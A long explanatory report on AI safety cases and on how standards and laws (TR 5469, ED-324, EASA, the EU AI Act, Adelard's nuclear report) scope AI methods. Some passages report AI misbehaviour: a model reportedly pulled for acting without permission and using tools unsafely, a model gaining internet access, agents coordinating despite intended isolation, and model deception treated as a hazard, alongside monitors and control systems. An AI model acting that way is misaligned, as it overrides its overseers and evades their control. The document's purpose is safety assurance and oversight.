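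Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion covers only covert subversion. Mowshowitz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. A model can do these things openly, so the conclusion doesn't rule them out. The argument also has no threshold for acceptable risk, which was a weakness of SMIRK's safety case too.

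### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that researchers on frontier AI have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the practice behind it. Their main complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify releasing a finished model, when a safety case should develop along with the system from its first design to its retirement. An aircraft, for example, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Testing an engine by firing birds at it is one step in that process, and passing the test would not be enough on its own.

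This criticism is fair for cases that rely on a model's test results but less fair for the literature as a whole, as Feakins and colleagues partly acknowledge. Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training, and later work at the UK government's AI Security Institute briefly discusses development.

Another complaint is that some claims rest directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. In one published template, test results directly support the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The missing argument would have to explain why the tests cover the skills an attacker needs, why attackers can be expected to fail where the testers did, and how long this will remain true. An assessor can dispute each part of that argument but can do little with scores alone.

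The definition of a hazard is also unclear. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes, which they define as events causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the harm reaches that level. Ordinary safety engineering would treat it as a hazard regardless of the scale of harm, like the unbraked aircraft at Warsaw.

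Feakins and colleagues' treatment of extreme risks is less convincing. Engineers usually assess risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity. If the severity is unlimited, as it might be for human extinction, even a negligible probability makes the risk unlimited. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to an unlimited loss, so somebody still has to decide which probabilities are small enough to accept.

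Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own safety argument. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below covers two hazardous events, a model deceiving its developers and a model helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

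In the weapons example, developers cannot remove all the relevant information from the training data. They can then train the model on human ratings of its answers and also train it to reason about safety rules. A named owner must accept or reduce the residual risk. This structure makes the decisions easier to trace, but the example doesn't include how much risk each step removes or how much the owner may accept, so a safety case could follow it and still fail to show that the model is safe enough.

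The critics' appeal to tradition also has limits. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed after disasters of their own. But the BIG paper concedes that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, and one of its authors, Habli, also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise.

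Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing safety cases will distort researchers' judgement, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk. Both could be right, because writing a safety case may lead developers to collect evidence, but people who must defend a conclusion tend to look for evidence in its favour. An independent critic with access to the same evidence would help counter this bias.

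### Wider boundaries and layered defences

Bloomfield and Rushby think developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. They would include the people who use a model, how those people adapt to it, and the service that delivers it. An update sent to every customer at once can cause harm even if the model is unchanged. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

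Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to two learned systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one that recognises faces in criminal cases (cited in Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). In both cases, they found previously unrecognised hazards in the surrounding organisations.

They also propose relying on the model as little as possible. They contrast "trustworthiness", where developers train, test and adjust the model until they trust it, with "dependability", where developers assume that the model will sometimes fail and surround it with guards. A guard may itself use AI, in which case a simpler guard monitors it, and so on until the last guard is conventional software that engineers can fully check.

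Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. A few lines of ordinary code can block any payment over £1,000 until a person approves it, however the agent reached its decision. A guard against misleading medical advice is much harder to build, because it must interpret the advice. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty for self-driving cars, where a guard must perceive the road, and conclude that in practice developers need both perspectives.

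The benefit of adding layers depends on whether they fail together, as it did with the car and its operator at Tempe. A monitor that uses a model similar to the agent's may miss the same mistakes the agent does, so a developer would have to test it on mistakes the agent actually makes.

Bloomfield and Rushby found in 2024 that none of the company or national frameworks they examined mentioned such architectures. Developers mostly proposed to adjust the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI has since moved some way towards their position. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers, including isolated computers, monitoring, and controls on the surrounding system, and says the company relies more on containment during training because it cannot yet rely on the model's behaviour.

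### Joining the model's case to the system's

The BIG argument from York, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", connects what a model's developer can show with what a product's developer must show. It has four parts:

- An ethics argument, which weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, and explains why the people affected should accept the trade-offs.
- A system safety argument, based on SACE, which covers the hazards of the whole product in its setting.
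- An argument for models with one purpose, based on AMLAS, the method that SMIRK's team followed.
- An argument for general-purpose models, which covers their capabilities, safeguards and test results.

For example, suppose a railway uses a language model to summarise 10,000 maintenance reports a year, and 100 of them describe a dangerous defect. The model's developer reports that it leaves out an important fact in 2% of summaries. In the railway's system argument, that rate becomes two missed defects a year. If an engineer also skims the original reports and catches nine in ten omissions, one defect is missed every five years. The railway and its regulator must then decide whether that is tolerable.

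The calculation also relies on assumptions that could be wrong. The developer may have measured the 2% on news articles, in which case it may not apply to maintenance reports, which are full of abbreviations. An engineer who gets good summaries every day may stop skimming the originals. A reviewer can find these assumptions in the BIG argument, but the railway still has to test them, which it can do only if the developer explains how it measured the 2%.

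### Templates for recurring problems

Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases and offer templates that combine them, so that developers don't each have to start from scratch. Four reusable patterns cover capabilities that developers discover during testing, comparisons where no correct answer exists, model updates, and decisions based on a risk threshold.

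Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Nobody can look up the correct score for a bid, so a developer might argue that the system is no worse than the people who previously did the job. Suppose two human assessors agree on 80% of bids, and the system agrees with a human assessor just as often. This supports the developer's claim, but if the assessors tend to underrate new companies, a system that imitates them will too. Matching the old process also does not establish that the new one is acceptable, because nobody certified the old one.

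Lee and colleagues also propose software to build safety cases, check them and store approved versions. This could help a regulator notice a missing item or an outdated test, but it would also make it easier to produce a complete-looking document without much thought, which safety engineers fear.

### Composing evidence about data, models and tools

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, goes further and proposes rules for combining evidence automatically. Each piece of evidence becomes a record with an identifier, a description, a measure, a value, the test conditions, a link to the results, and a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested. If someone changes the model, the fingerprint no longer matches, so silent updates can be detected. However, a company that uses a model over the internet has no file to fingerprint, so it would depend on the supplier.

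Zhao's rules cover three situations:

- A component changes into something else. A dataset may contain no personal information, which is a matter of yes or no. After training, the question becomes how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data, which needs a test and a score between 0 and 1.
- Components work side by side. If two image classifiers vote, and their scores for accuracy under attack are 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative estimate.
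- A claim depends on other claims. A system that answers questions from a set of documents counts as "truthful" if the documents passed an accuracy check and the search tool finds more than 90% of the relevant ones.

The voting rule is less conservative than it seems. On 100 attacked images, the first classifier is wrong on 20 and the second on 40. If these are different images, both are right on only 40, so a system that acts only when both agree would give the right answer 40% of the time. Zhao allows for other rules, but an engineer has to know how the errors overlap to choose a safe one, which two separate scores do not show.

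The definition of "truthful" has a similar gap. Even if the documents are accurate and the search tool finds the right one, the language model can misstate its contents. Automated checks would still report that the requirements were satisfied, because none of the requirements covers this error. The method can enforce only the safety argument that people wrote.

### When agents interact

Combining records is even harder when the components are agents that influence each other, because the group can show emergent behaviour. A simple model with invented numbers, in which agents exchange messages, shows how tests of one agent can miss this behaviour.

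Suppose an agent believes 5% of the false statements it receives from other agents, and repeats each one it believes to n colleagues chosen at random. The average number of new believers that each believer creates is:

R = 0.05 × n

With ten colleagues, R is 0.5. The statement soon dies out, after two agents on average have believed it, including the first. With 30 colleagues, R is 1.5. The statement may still die out early, but otherwise it spreads to a share z of all the agents, where:

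z = 1 − e<sup>−Rz</sup>

For R = 1.5, z is about 0.58, so about 580 agents in a group of 1,000 would come to believe it. A test of one agent gives the same 5% in both cases. The outcomes differ because the number of colleagues differs, and the company that connects the agents, not the model's developer, chooses that number.

This calculation assumes that each agent forms its beliefs independently, but copies of one model may well share beliefs. If the 5% consists of statements that every copy believes, such a statement will reach practically all the agents even if each has only ten colleagues. An assessor therefore needs to know how often one agent is wrong, how much the agents' errors overlap, and how the company connects the agents.

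METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many agents in a July evaluation had acted together although their designers had meant to keep them isolated. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models test whether they can communicate with agents they should be isolated from, which tests the group as well as the model. The four claims Apollo is assessing concern what models do and what monitors can detect, so a developer would have to add a claim about how agents affect each other.

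### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. OpenAI had paused training its most capable models that month after one of them gained limited internet access.

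卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the review process that OpenAI proposed:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering the model's training, its containment and its monitoring.
2. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Each can veto the run.
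4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

This answers part of the engineers' criticism, because the argument has to exist while developers can still change the training. The dissenting report also addresses Greenblatt's worry. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, which loses time and money when a training run stops. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

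OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, with its models cut off from the internet. The date comes from The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a safety case was finished before training resumed.

By November, every research task in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety justification, according to The Insider. OpenAI had also introduced a system called Control Room, which can stop a task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers, as a failed railway signal should stop trains. The decision to intervene can come from a language model acting as a monitor, so Control Room, though a conventional safeguard, still depends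 partly on a learned component.

On 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. These reviews extend the checks beyond training, although a review is not necessarily a full safety case.

The outside assessments are meant to complement the safety cases. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they will not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. An assessor who sees only selected models and data can test the premises of a safety case, but may miss a problem that the case leaves out.

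On 30 November, OpenAI proposed an industry-wide limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers show that their safeguards are sufficient. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Premise 4 in the argument above would then become a condition for building more powerful models. To apply that condition, developers would have to agree on how many failures a monitor may miss. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which could set that number.

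## Which AI methods standards and laws cover

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would cover the most capable general-purpose models. Other rule-makers face methods ranging from hand-written rules to evolved circuits, and must first decide which to cover. ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, sort AI systems into categories. Aviation's standards bodies have started with one kind of machine learning. The European Union has adopted a broad legal definition of AI. A report for Britain's nuclear regulator starts with the whole system that contains the AI component.

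### Sorting AI by use and by technology

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, is about functional safety, the part of safety that depends on the correct working of protective systems, such as a cut-out that switches off a boiler before it overheats. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it.

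TR 5469 classifies AI on two scales. The first, the usage level, describes the AI's role. The table's last column applies this scale to examples from earlier sections and to a boiler.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | SMIRK's pedestrian detector |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A model that warns technicians that SMIRK's camera is wearing out |
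| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions | The solver that computed the ACAS X table |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A language model that helps to design a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A program that runs a boiler hotter, so that the cut-out has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept apart from it | A program that reads the boiler's records but cannot send it commands |

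A system's level can change even if its technology stays the same. If SMIRK's detector only counted pedestrians for a traffic survey, on a computer with no link to the brakes, it would be at level D.

The second scale is the technology class, which describes how far developers can rely on existing safety standards:

- Class I: they can develop and review the technology using those standards.
- Class II: the standards are not enough, but other known methods can show that the technology has the properties it needs.
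- Class III: no known set of methods can show this.

TCAS II, ACAS X and SMIRK illustrate the classes, although aircraft and cars have their own safety standards. The written rules of TCAS II fit Class I because reviewers can compare each rule with a requirement and look for contradictions and gaps, as they would with any software.

The optimised table in ACAS X is harder to classify. The software that looks up advisories is Class I, but the table itself is probably Class II, because ordinary software checks can confirm that the aircraft gives the advisory in the table but not that the advisory is good. To judge that, reviewers need simulated encounters and, ideally, the designers' model and penalties.

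The class depends on what developers have to prove as well as on the technique. SMIRK's deep network cannot be Class I, because it has no written design more detailed than "detect pedestrians" to review. Its developers could argue for Class II on the strength of their safety case. For use on real roads, Class III is arguable, since there is no known way to show that such a detector fails rarely enough. The networks that compress the ACAS Xu table are also deep networks, but they fit Class II more easily because engineers can compare them with the table at every grid point.

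A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing a technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed TR 5469. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, but gives specific details on machine learning. It would therefore cover an evolved circuit but give the circuit's developer less practical help. The specification was still unfinished in spring 2026. The comment period on a committee draft of the part containing examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April.

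### One kind of learning in aircraft

Aviation's standards bodies chose a much narrower scope. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint AI committee, which is writing a single standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains why existing standards are not enough. Those standards are based on the assumption that people design software in a form others can understand and that reviewers can trace the code back to requirements, but neither is true of a trained model.

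The first issue covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers. The model must not change after training, and it can be used on crewed or uncrewed aircraft or in air traffic management. The draft leaves out information security and human factors, although Stroeve's simulations of collision avoidance suggest that pilots' responses can matter more than the avoidance logic.

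The draft also limits how critical the function may be. Aviation engineers assign airborne software a level from A to E according to how serious a failure would be, with A for catastrophic failures. The draft goes no higher than level C, the level for major failures. If engineers classed the failure of a collision avoidance network as hazardous, the next category up, they could not use the standard. The committee justifies the limit on the grounds that the technology is new.

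The draft's main subject is learning assurance, the work of showing that the training process produced a suitable model. It treats one or more models, together with the data processing they need, as a single "machine learning constituent". Conventional standards still apply to the system around it. For a camera system that helps pilots find a runway, the work might go like this:

1. Engineers assess the effects of a failure. If these call for level A or B, they have to choose another technology.
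2. They specify the runways, weather and distances that the constituent must handle, and how often it may be wrong.
3. They derive requirements for the training images from this and check that the images meet them.
4. They train the model, stop all further learning and test it on separate images.
5. They install it on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because rounding its numbers to save memory can change its answers.

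The committee describes safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds. SMIRK shows the risk of this approach. Its overall miss rate met the limit, but its miss rate for the construction worker probably did not. To protect everyone, engineers also need to apply the threshold to separate groups and conditions.

The committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from its first ballot, but missed that date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, lists the standard as still under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning and other techniques in a second issue.

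### The European aviation regulator

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications build on EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 AI assists people, and Level 2 AI works with them as part of a team.

EASA's proposal covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in examples that have no labelled answers. EASA's specifications could therefore cover a manufacturer's unsupervised model while the first issue of ED-324 offers no method for assuring it. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal also deals with human factors and ethics, and that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI later.

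The first proposal is a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build that framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA also managed a two-year research project to identify concrete ways of meeting its learning assurance requirements, according to its announcement of the project's final report.

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the American and European frameworks as complementary but different, and proposes either harmonising them or finding practical ways for them to coexist. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's earlier guidance for Level 1. A special condition is an extra requirement for a product with features that the ordinary rules did not foresee. In this case, the ordinary rules lacked adequate provisions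 on explaining an AI system's behaviour and assessing its ethics.

### The EU's broad definition

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The definition names no technique. A system may adapt after deployment but does not have to, so a model that never changes can count as AI. The wording follows an OECD definition that the United States, the United Kingdom and the United Nations have also used (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025, *INSYTE*).

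A rule-based system counts as AI under the EU AI Act only if it "infers". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists two ways to build a system that infers: machine learning, and approaches that reason from logic or encoded knowledge. It excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically by following rules defined solely by people.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 classify an early expert system for medical diagnosis as AI, because it draws conclusions about a patient from knowledge that doctors encoded. They exclude sorting a database, predicting a price from its past average, and playing chess with classical search rules. They also exclude some systems that only improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

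The boundary is hard to draw in practice. Suppose a hospital program has two rules:

- If a patient has a fever and a fast pulse, suspect an infection.
- If the program suspects an infection and blood pressure is low, call a doctor.

A general reasoning program could combine these rules to reach its conclusion, and a developer could reasonably describe that as inference from encoded knowledge. A programmer could also merge them into the single rule "if fever, fast pulse and low blood pressure, call a doctor", which looks like an ordinary rule written by a person. Both versions call a doctor for the same patients, so they are equally safe, but only the first is likely to count as AI.

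Statistical tools are also hard to classify. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in their passage on optimisation, so it is unclear whether the first Epic sepsis score, a logistic regression, would count as AI. The second version, which uses decision trees fitted to data, almost certainly would. It is also unclear whether an optimised table like the one in ACAS X would count, because the solver arguably derived how to generate outputs but the finished product only looks them up.

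### What high-risk status requires

Most of the Act's safety duties apply only to high-risk systems. One group consists of AI in products that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as a safety component of a lift. The other consists of listed uses, including safety components in the management of road traffic or electricity supply. The developer of a high-risk system must:

- manage its risks throughout its life;
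- use relevant and sufficiently representative data;
- write technical documentation and enable the system to log events;
- give the organisations that use it clear instructions;
- design it so that people can oversee it effectively;
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Most of these duties apply whatever the method, but the data rules depend on whether developers trained a model. If they did not, the rules apply only to test data, so an expert system needs good test cases but no training set. The Act gives no figure for "appropriate" accuracy, so SMIRK's developers would still have had to justify their 93%.

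Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For aircraft, EASA instead writes the requirements into aviation rules.

### Starting from the whole system

Adelard, a safety consultancy, wrote *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The report concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. In British nuclear practice, the safety case for a computer-based system has two parts. The developers show that they followed good practice throughout development, and an independent team tests and analyses the result. AI weakens both parts, because developers have no settled good practice to follow and independent testers can usually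 only try inputs on a model they cannot interpret.

Adelard therefore recommends justifying the wider system. It calls this an "AI-modulated system" because the usual term, "AI-enabled", implies that the AI is an improvement. The system includes everything that shapes its behaviour, and Adelard's ecosystem model lists the elements an analyst should consider. The table applies the model to an invented program that controls a cooling valve.

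| Part of the model | Some of its elements | A problem an analyst might find |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Training data, model, division of tasks between people and AI | The training data includes no heatwave |
| Operation | Sensors, screens, operators, valve, monitors | Operators cannot see why the valve has moved |
| Suppliers | Cloud services, providers of ready-made models | The provider withdraws the version that engineers tested |
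| Governance | Regulators, safety policies, public review | Nobody has the authority to switch the program off |

The model does not show how the elements affect each other, because this differs between systems. Analysts have to work it out before they look for hazards. STPA's control diagrams would suit this task.

Adelard identifies three claims that could justify using the AI component. The plant may be safe whatever the component does. If it is not, other equipment or people may prevent the component's mistakes from causing harm. If they cannot, the component may reduce other risks by more than the risk it adds, so that the total risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

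Showing that the AI cannot cause harm is not enough by itself. If a mechanical stop keeps the cooling valve within safe positions, no command from the program can cause harm, but the same would be true if the commands were random. The operator would therefore still have to show that the AI controls the valve better than a conventional device.

### Adelard's monitors

The second claim often depends on automatic monitors. Adelard describes three types:

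- Environment monitors check that the conditions and inputs are ones the AI can handle.
- Health monitors look for signs of trouble inside the model, such as low confidence.
- Behaviour monitors check that the outputs stay within safe limits.

Engineers should consider three regions when they set these limits. Suppose the cooling plant is safe when the water entering it is between 5 and 30°C, and tests show that the program works well between 10 and 35°C. Adelard would call these ranges the safe region and the effective region. The third region, the operational envelope, is where engineers expect the system to work. It must fit inside the other two, so they might choose 12 to 28°C. At 33°C the plant would be unsafe even though the program still worked well, and at 7°C the plant would be safe but engineers wouldn't know how well the program controlled it.

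Real regions are much harder to define because an image has millions of pixel values, and a model that works for two similar images may fail for one in between. A monitor that learns what is normal from the training data can also have the same gaps as that data, as SMIRK's did when it rejected the construction worker. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, and warns that a model's confidence score is not a probability.

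When a monitor detects a problem, something else must take over. Adelard expects this to be a person in most cases, because if a conventional program could do the job, engineers would have used it instead of AI. Adelard recognises that a human supervisor helps only if they can spot the danger and act in time. At Tempe, the person who should have taken over was not watching the road. Adelard wants more research on how operators can detect AI errors.

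Prospects are best for tasks where conventional software can check an answer before anyone uses it. An AI that designs components could fail 99 times in 100 and still be useful if a reliable check finds the one good design. The evolved antennas were designed in much this way.

Adelard sometimes overstates the difference between AI and other software. It argues that if engineers could specify the right output for every input, they would probably not need AI. The ACAS Xu networks are an exception, because the table specifies every answer and the networks are used to save memory. Most of Adelard's other objections, such as opaque models and unpredictable retraining, concern machine learning. They barely apply to an expert system with a small set of written rules, which Adelard also counts as AI.

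### Systems that keep learning

Continuous learning means that a model keeps changing in operation. This is attractive because sensors age and a plant may start running differently, so a model that never changes may gradually become less accurate.

Test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. If the valve program changes itself overnight, the next morning's version has no record of failure-free hours.

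To rely on the old evidence, engineers would have to show that every change the program could make is safe. Adelard considers this "likely to be infeasible in most cases" and would limit such systems to uses where any future behaviour is tolerable. The mechanical stop on the valve could make any behaviour of the program tolerable. TR 5469 similarly warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the system's behaviour changes after engineers have tested it.

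The first issue of ED-324 excludes continuous learning, whereas the EU AI Act allows it. Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. If they describe planned changes in advance, those changes do not require a new assessment. The FDA accepts similar change plans for medical devices.

A safer arrangement is to let a copy of the model learn without controlling anything. Engineers test the copy and install it only if it passes, so the plant always runs a version that doesn't change during operation. The system adapts more slowly, and engineers have to repeat the tests for each update. Adelard warns that retraining can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change, so a short test of the intended improvement would not be enough.

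### Describing properties instead of techniques

INSYTE, developed by Porter and colleagues, describes a system by eight properties instead of assigning it to a technique. Users score each property from 0 to 5 and plot the results on a chart with eight axes:

- Design: how little the developers specified about how the system should work, and how well it adapts to uncertainty and change.
- Function: how many kinds of task it performs, and how complex they are.
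- Environment: how varied its surroundings are, and how quickly they change.
- Independence: how little it relies on people to intervene, and how little they monitor it.

Porter and colleagues want to replace single scales of autonomy, which can hide important differences, with a chart. The chart can show worrying combinations, such as a rigid system in rapidly changing surroundings. It can also show when a human supervisor is expected to check complex outputs as they appear, which few people can do.

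INSYTE still depends partly on technique, as a comparison of two aircraft collision-avoidance systems shows. TCAS II and ACAS Xa work in the same airspace, with the same pilots and nearly the same displays, so they should score about the same on seven axes. They differ in how much their developers specified. TCAS II scores 0 because people wrote all its rules. ACAS Xa does not fit any level well, because its designers set high-level objectives, which suggests level 5, but also fully specified the model of the environment, which suggests level 3. The levels distinguish written rules from learning but barely cover optimisation, which ACAS Xa uses.

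Sixteen people tried INSYTE on systems they knew, and 15 thought it could be useful in their work. All nine people in the second round found the process easy enough to use, although Porter and colleagues counted "some effort" as easy enough. They did not test whether separate teams would score a system the same way, or whether the scores predict accidents.

Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the charts to calculate an overall risk score. The score would also need to account for how bad a failure would be, which none of the eight properties measures. For example, a controller for a toy boat and one for a reactor's cooling pump could have identical charts.

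### Should rules depend on the method?

The standards and laws differ most in whether they cover older AI methods and the newest ones. TR 5469 can cover both. The table compares the scopes of the other approaches that define one.

| Method | ED-324, first issue | EASA's first proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | No | Knowledge-based systems later | Only if the system draws inferences from them |
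| Optimised table | No | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Fixed network trained on labelled examples | Yes, up to level C | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Planned for second issue | Later | Yes |
| Generative model | No | Later | Yes |

A method marked "no" may still be regulated. Existing aviation software standards already cover written rules and the code that reads a table. Generative models in aircraft remain a gap because they cannot provide the traceability those standards require.

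Method-neutral rules, which apply however a system was built, treat a hazard as equally serious whatever causes it. The written braking rules in Uber's car contributed to the Tempe crash, and a standard for neural networks alone would have missed them. Method-neutral rules also give developers no reason to relabel a product, as the hospital in the example could do by merging two rules into one. They suit systems that mix methods, and they do not become outdated when a new technique appears. By contrast, the first issue of ED-324 will leave out generative models, although its committee began work in 2019.

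However, a rule that ignores the method may give little guidance on how to apply it. "Show that the system is acceptably safe" contains no instruction to check whether the training images include construction workers. A more detailed neutral rule may require something that only one method can provide. A requirement to trace every line of code to its purpose is reasonable for TCAS II but would rule out every deep network, even one that engineers had checked against a complete table.

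The better approach is to set the same safety target for every method and ask for different evidence that a system meets it. Suppose three suppliers offer collision avoidance for a delivery drone. The regulator could set one limit on the share of near collisions that remain, and another on the number that the system itself causes. It would test all three products on the same simulated encounters, with imperfect sensors and with operators who sometimes fail to respond. Each supplier would also have to provide evidence suited to its method:

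- Written rules: a review of the rules for contradictions, gaps and thresholds that do not fit the real world.
- An optimised table: the model and penalties behind it.
- Neural networks: a comparison with the table at every grid point, and a closed-loop analysis.

This still requires people who understand each method. Regulators would have to update the lists of evidence as techniques change, but they could do so without reconsidering how many collisions are acceptable. If a new method had no list yet, they could restrict it to roles where its failures cannot cause harm, such as TR 5469's level D.
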